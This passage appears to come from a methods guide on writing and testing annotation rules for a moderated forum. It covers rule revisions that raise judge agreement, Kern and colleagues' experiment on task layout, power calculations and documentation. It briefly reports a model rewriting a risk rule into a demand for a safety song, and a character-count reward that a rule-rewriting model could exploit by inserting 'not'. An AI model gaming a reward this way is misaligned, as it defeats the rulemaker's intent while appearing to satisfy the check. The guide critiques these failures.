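A shared method also makes judges more consistent, but their consistency doesn't show that they have chosen the right reading of a rule. For example, "you muppet" between old friends is an insult under a narrow reading of the forum's rule but may not be under a broad one. Instructing judges to use either reading could raise agreement, so the moderators have to decide which one they mean.

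For the second approach, one model judged each rule under all 12 methods, and another rewrote the rule to bring the verdicts together. The researchers refined five rules, including these three:

| An answer originally had to | The revised rule requires it to | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
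| Respect people's privacy, property and other rights | Not infringe those rights | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each of the five chosen revisions, most found no substantial change in meaning. But the first revision replaces a duty to oppose torture with a duty not to endorse it. (One passage of the paper describes this change in reverse.) A response that gives a bread recipe arguably breaks the original rule, because it does nothing to oppose torture, but it clearly doesn't break the new one. Some of the increase in agreement may come from conversations unrelated to torture, to which the new rule barely applies.

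A worse revision came from a method that showed a model three difficult conversations and asked it to write a clearer rule. The model turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include at least one original song or rhyme promoting safety. Judges can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song, but the human reviewers gave this revision an average score of −0.86, on a scale from −1 (a significant change in meaning) to 1 (no change).

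The researchers' other method used reinforcement learning and also rewarded the model for staying close to the original wording. Reviewers usually rated its revisions better. But the reward measured closeness by counting changed characters, so the model could reverse a rule's meaning by adding "not" and lose little reward.

He and colleagues concede that consistent judgments may not match the rulemaker's intent. To check for this, the forum can have its moderators label perhaps 50 comments, including sarcastic and borderline ones, before anyone rewrites the rule. Suppose someone then proposes that a comment is an insult only if it contains a word from a fixed list. Annotators would agree almost perfectly, but "Nice work, genius" would no longer count as an insult. The forum could find that mistake by comparing the annotators' labels with the moderators', but not from the agreement score alone.

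### Testing two versions on random groups

Even a sensible revision can have unexpected effects. Comparing labels from before and after the revision can't isolate those effects, because the later annotators may be more practised or the later comments easier. A split-sample test of the old and new versions over the same period avoids this problem.

Kern and colleagues provide a good model for testing a revision. They recruited 917 people through Prolific and randomly assigned them to five versions of a task that differed only in how the questions were arranged. Everyone read the same definitions, and each version collected three labels for essentially all of the same 3,000 tweets.

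| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

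The arrangement alone moved both shares by about seven percentage points. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen, which produced the fewest labels of both kinds, is the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators may have ticked one label and moved on, or they may have looked too hard for a difference between the labels because they saw them together. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers say they should have added a version with the buttons in reverse order.

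They then trained BERT models on the labels from each version and tested them on labels pooled from all five. Accuracy, averaged over tweets with and without offensive language, ranged from 77.2% for the single-screen version to 80.2% for the third version in the table. The models differed more clearly in their predictions of offensive language. The four trained on two-screen labels agreed closely with one another (an alpha of 0.86 to 0.90) but less with the model trained on single-screen labels (0.68 to 0.75). For hate speech, no version stood out in this way.

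None of the versions was clearly best. The tweets have no agreed correct labels, so a higher share of "hate speech" could mean that annotators caught more of it or that they applied the label too readily. The forum's test would be easier to interpret, because it can compare both groups with the moderators' labels. Kern and colleagues suggest collecting labels with several designs when nobody knows which is best, so that a dataset doesn't depend on just one.

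### How many annotators the test needs

Suppose the forum wants to detect a fall in "insult" labels from 40% under the old instructions to 30% under the new ones. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. It also wants 80% power, meaning that if the real difference is ten points, the test will detect it four times out of five. The number of independent labels needed in each group is

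*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.4 and *p*₂ = 0.3, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353.

Labels from the same person are not independent, because a strict annotator is strict across comments. If each annotator gives *m* labels, and any two labels from the same annotator have a correlation of ρ, the forum has to multiply 353 by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For 20 labels per annotator and a correlation of 0.03, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.03 = 1.57, so each group needs about 554 labels, or 28 annotators.

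| Labels per annotator | Correlation | Labels per group | Annotators per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03 | 554 | 28 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 1,024 | 52 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1,401 | 15 |

Asking each person for more labels reduces the number of people needed but requires far more labels in total. With a correlation of 0.03, the forum needs at least 353 × 0.03 ≈ 11 people per group, however many labels each person gives. The forum can estimate the correlation from its pilot, but with six annotators the estimate will be rough.

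The number of labels the test needs also depends on which comments the forum cares about. If the new rule cuts "insult" labels for comments about public figures from 50% to 10%, fewer than 20 independent labels per group would be enough to detect the change. Side effects on other comments are harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% takes about 1,470 independent labels per group, four times as many as detecting a ten-point fall.

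Both groups should label the same comments. Otherwise one group might happen to get more insulting ones, and the resulting difference in labels would look like an effect of the instructions. The test still needs many comments, because the new wording may affect some far more than others.

Suppose this effect varies between comments with a standard deviation of 20 points. If all 28 annotators in each group label the same 20 comments, the choice of comments alone adds a standard error of 20 / √20 ≈ 4.5 points to the estimated effect. If each group instead divides 140 comments among its annotators, with four labels per comment, the choice of comments adds only 20 / √140 ≈ 1.7 points. The analysis should account for variation between annotators and between comments, because treating each group's 560 labels as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

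This also affects how far Kern and colleagues' smaller differences can be trusted. They report that the share labelled hate speech differed significantly between the two versions with two screens per tweet, at 29.6% and 28.2%. With about 9,000 labels in each version, that 1.4-point gap would be only about two standard errors if the labels were independent. Using the same tweets in both versions makes the comparison more precise, but collecting about 50 labels from each annotator makes it less so. The gaps of about seven points are much more reliable.

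### What to publish

Anyone who uses the forum's labels later will need to know how it collected them. Kern and colleagues suggest that poor documentation may explain why researchers had trouble recreating the well-known image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The forum should publish at least the following:

| What to publish | What the forum would include |
|---|---|
| Exact question | The full wording, and whether it asks about a fact or a broken rule |
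| Context statement | Everything annotators read about the use of their labels, and when they read it |
| Response options | All five labels, their order, and whether they shared a screen with other questions |
| Unsure answers | How many there were, what annotators earned for them, and whether the forum kept, dropped or replaced them |
| Versions of the instructions | Each version with its dates, including the examples added after the pilot |
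| Individual labels | One row per annotator and comment, with the version of the instructions that the annotator followed |

Individual labels matter most, because they let other people combine the answers in their own way. The forum should replace annotators' names with random codes, especially if the annotators are members, and tell them before they start that their labels will be published. It should also keep the labels made under the old instructions separate from the new ones. Otherwise, a later reader will find "The transport minister is a clown" labelled both "insult" and "neither", and may conclude that the annotators disagreed when the rule had changed.
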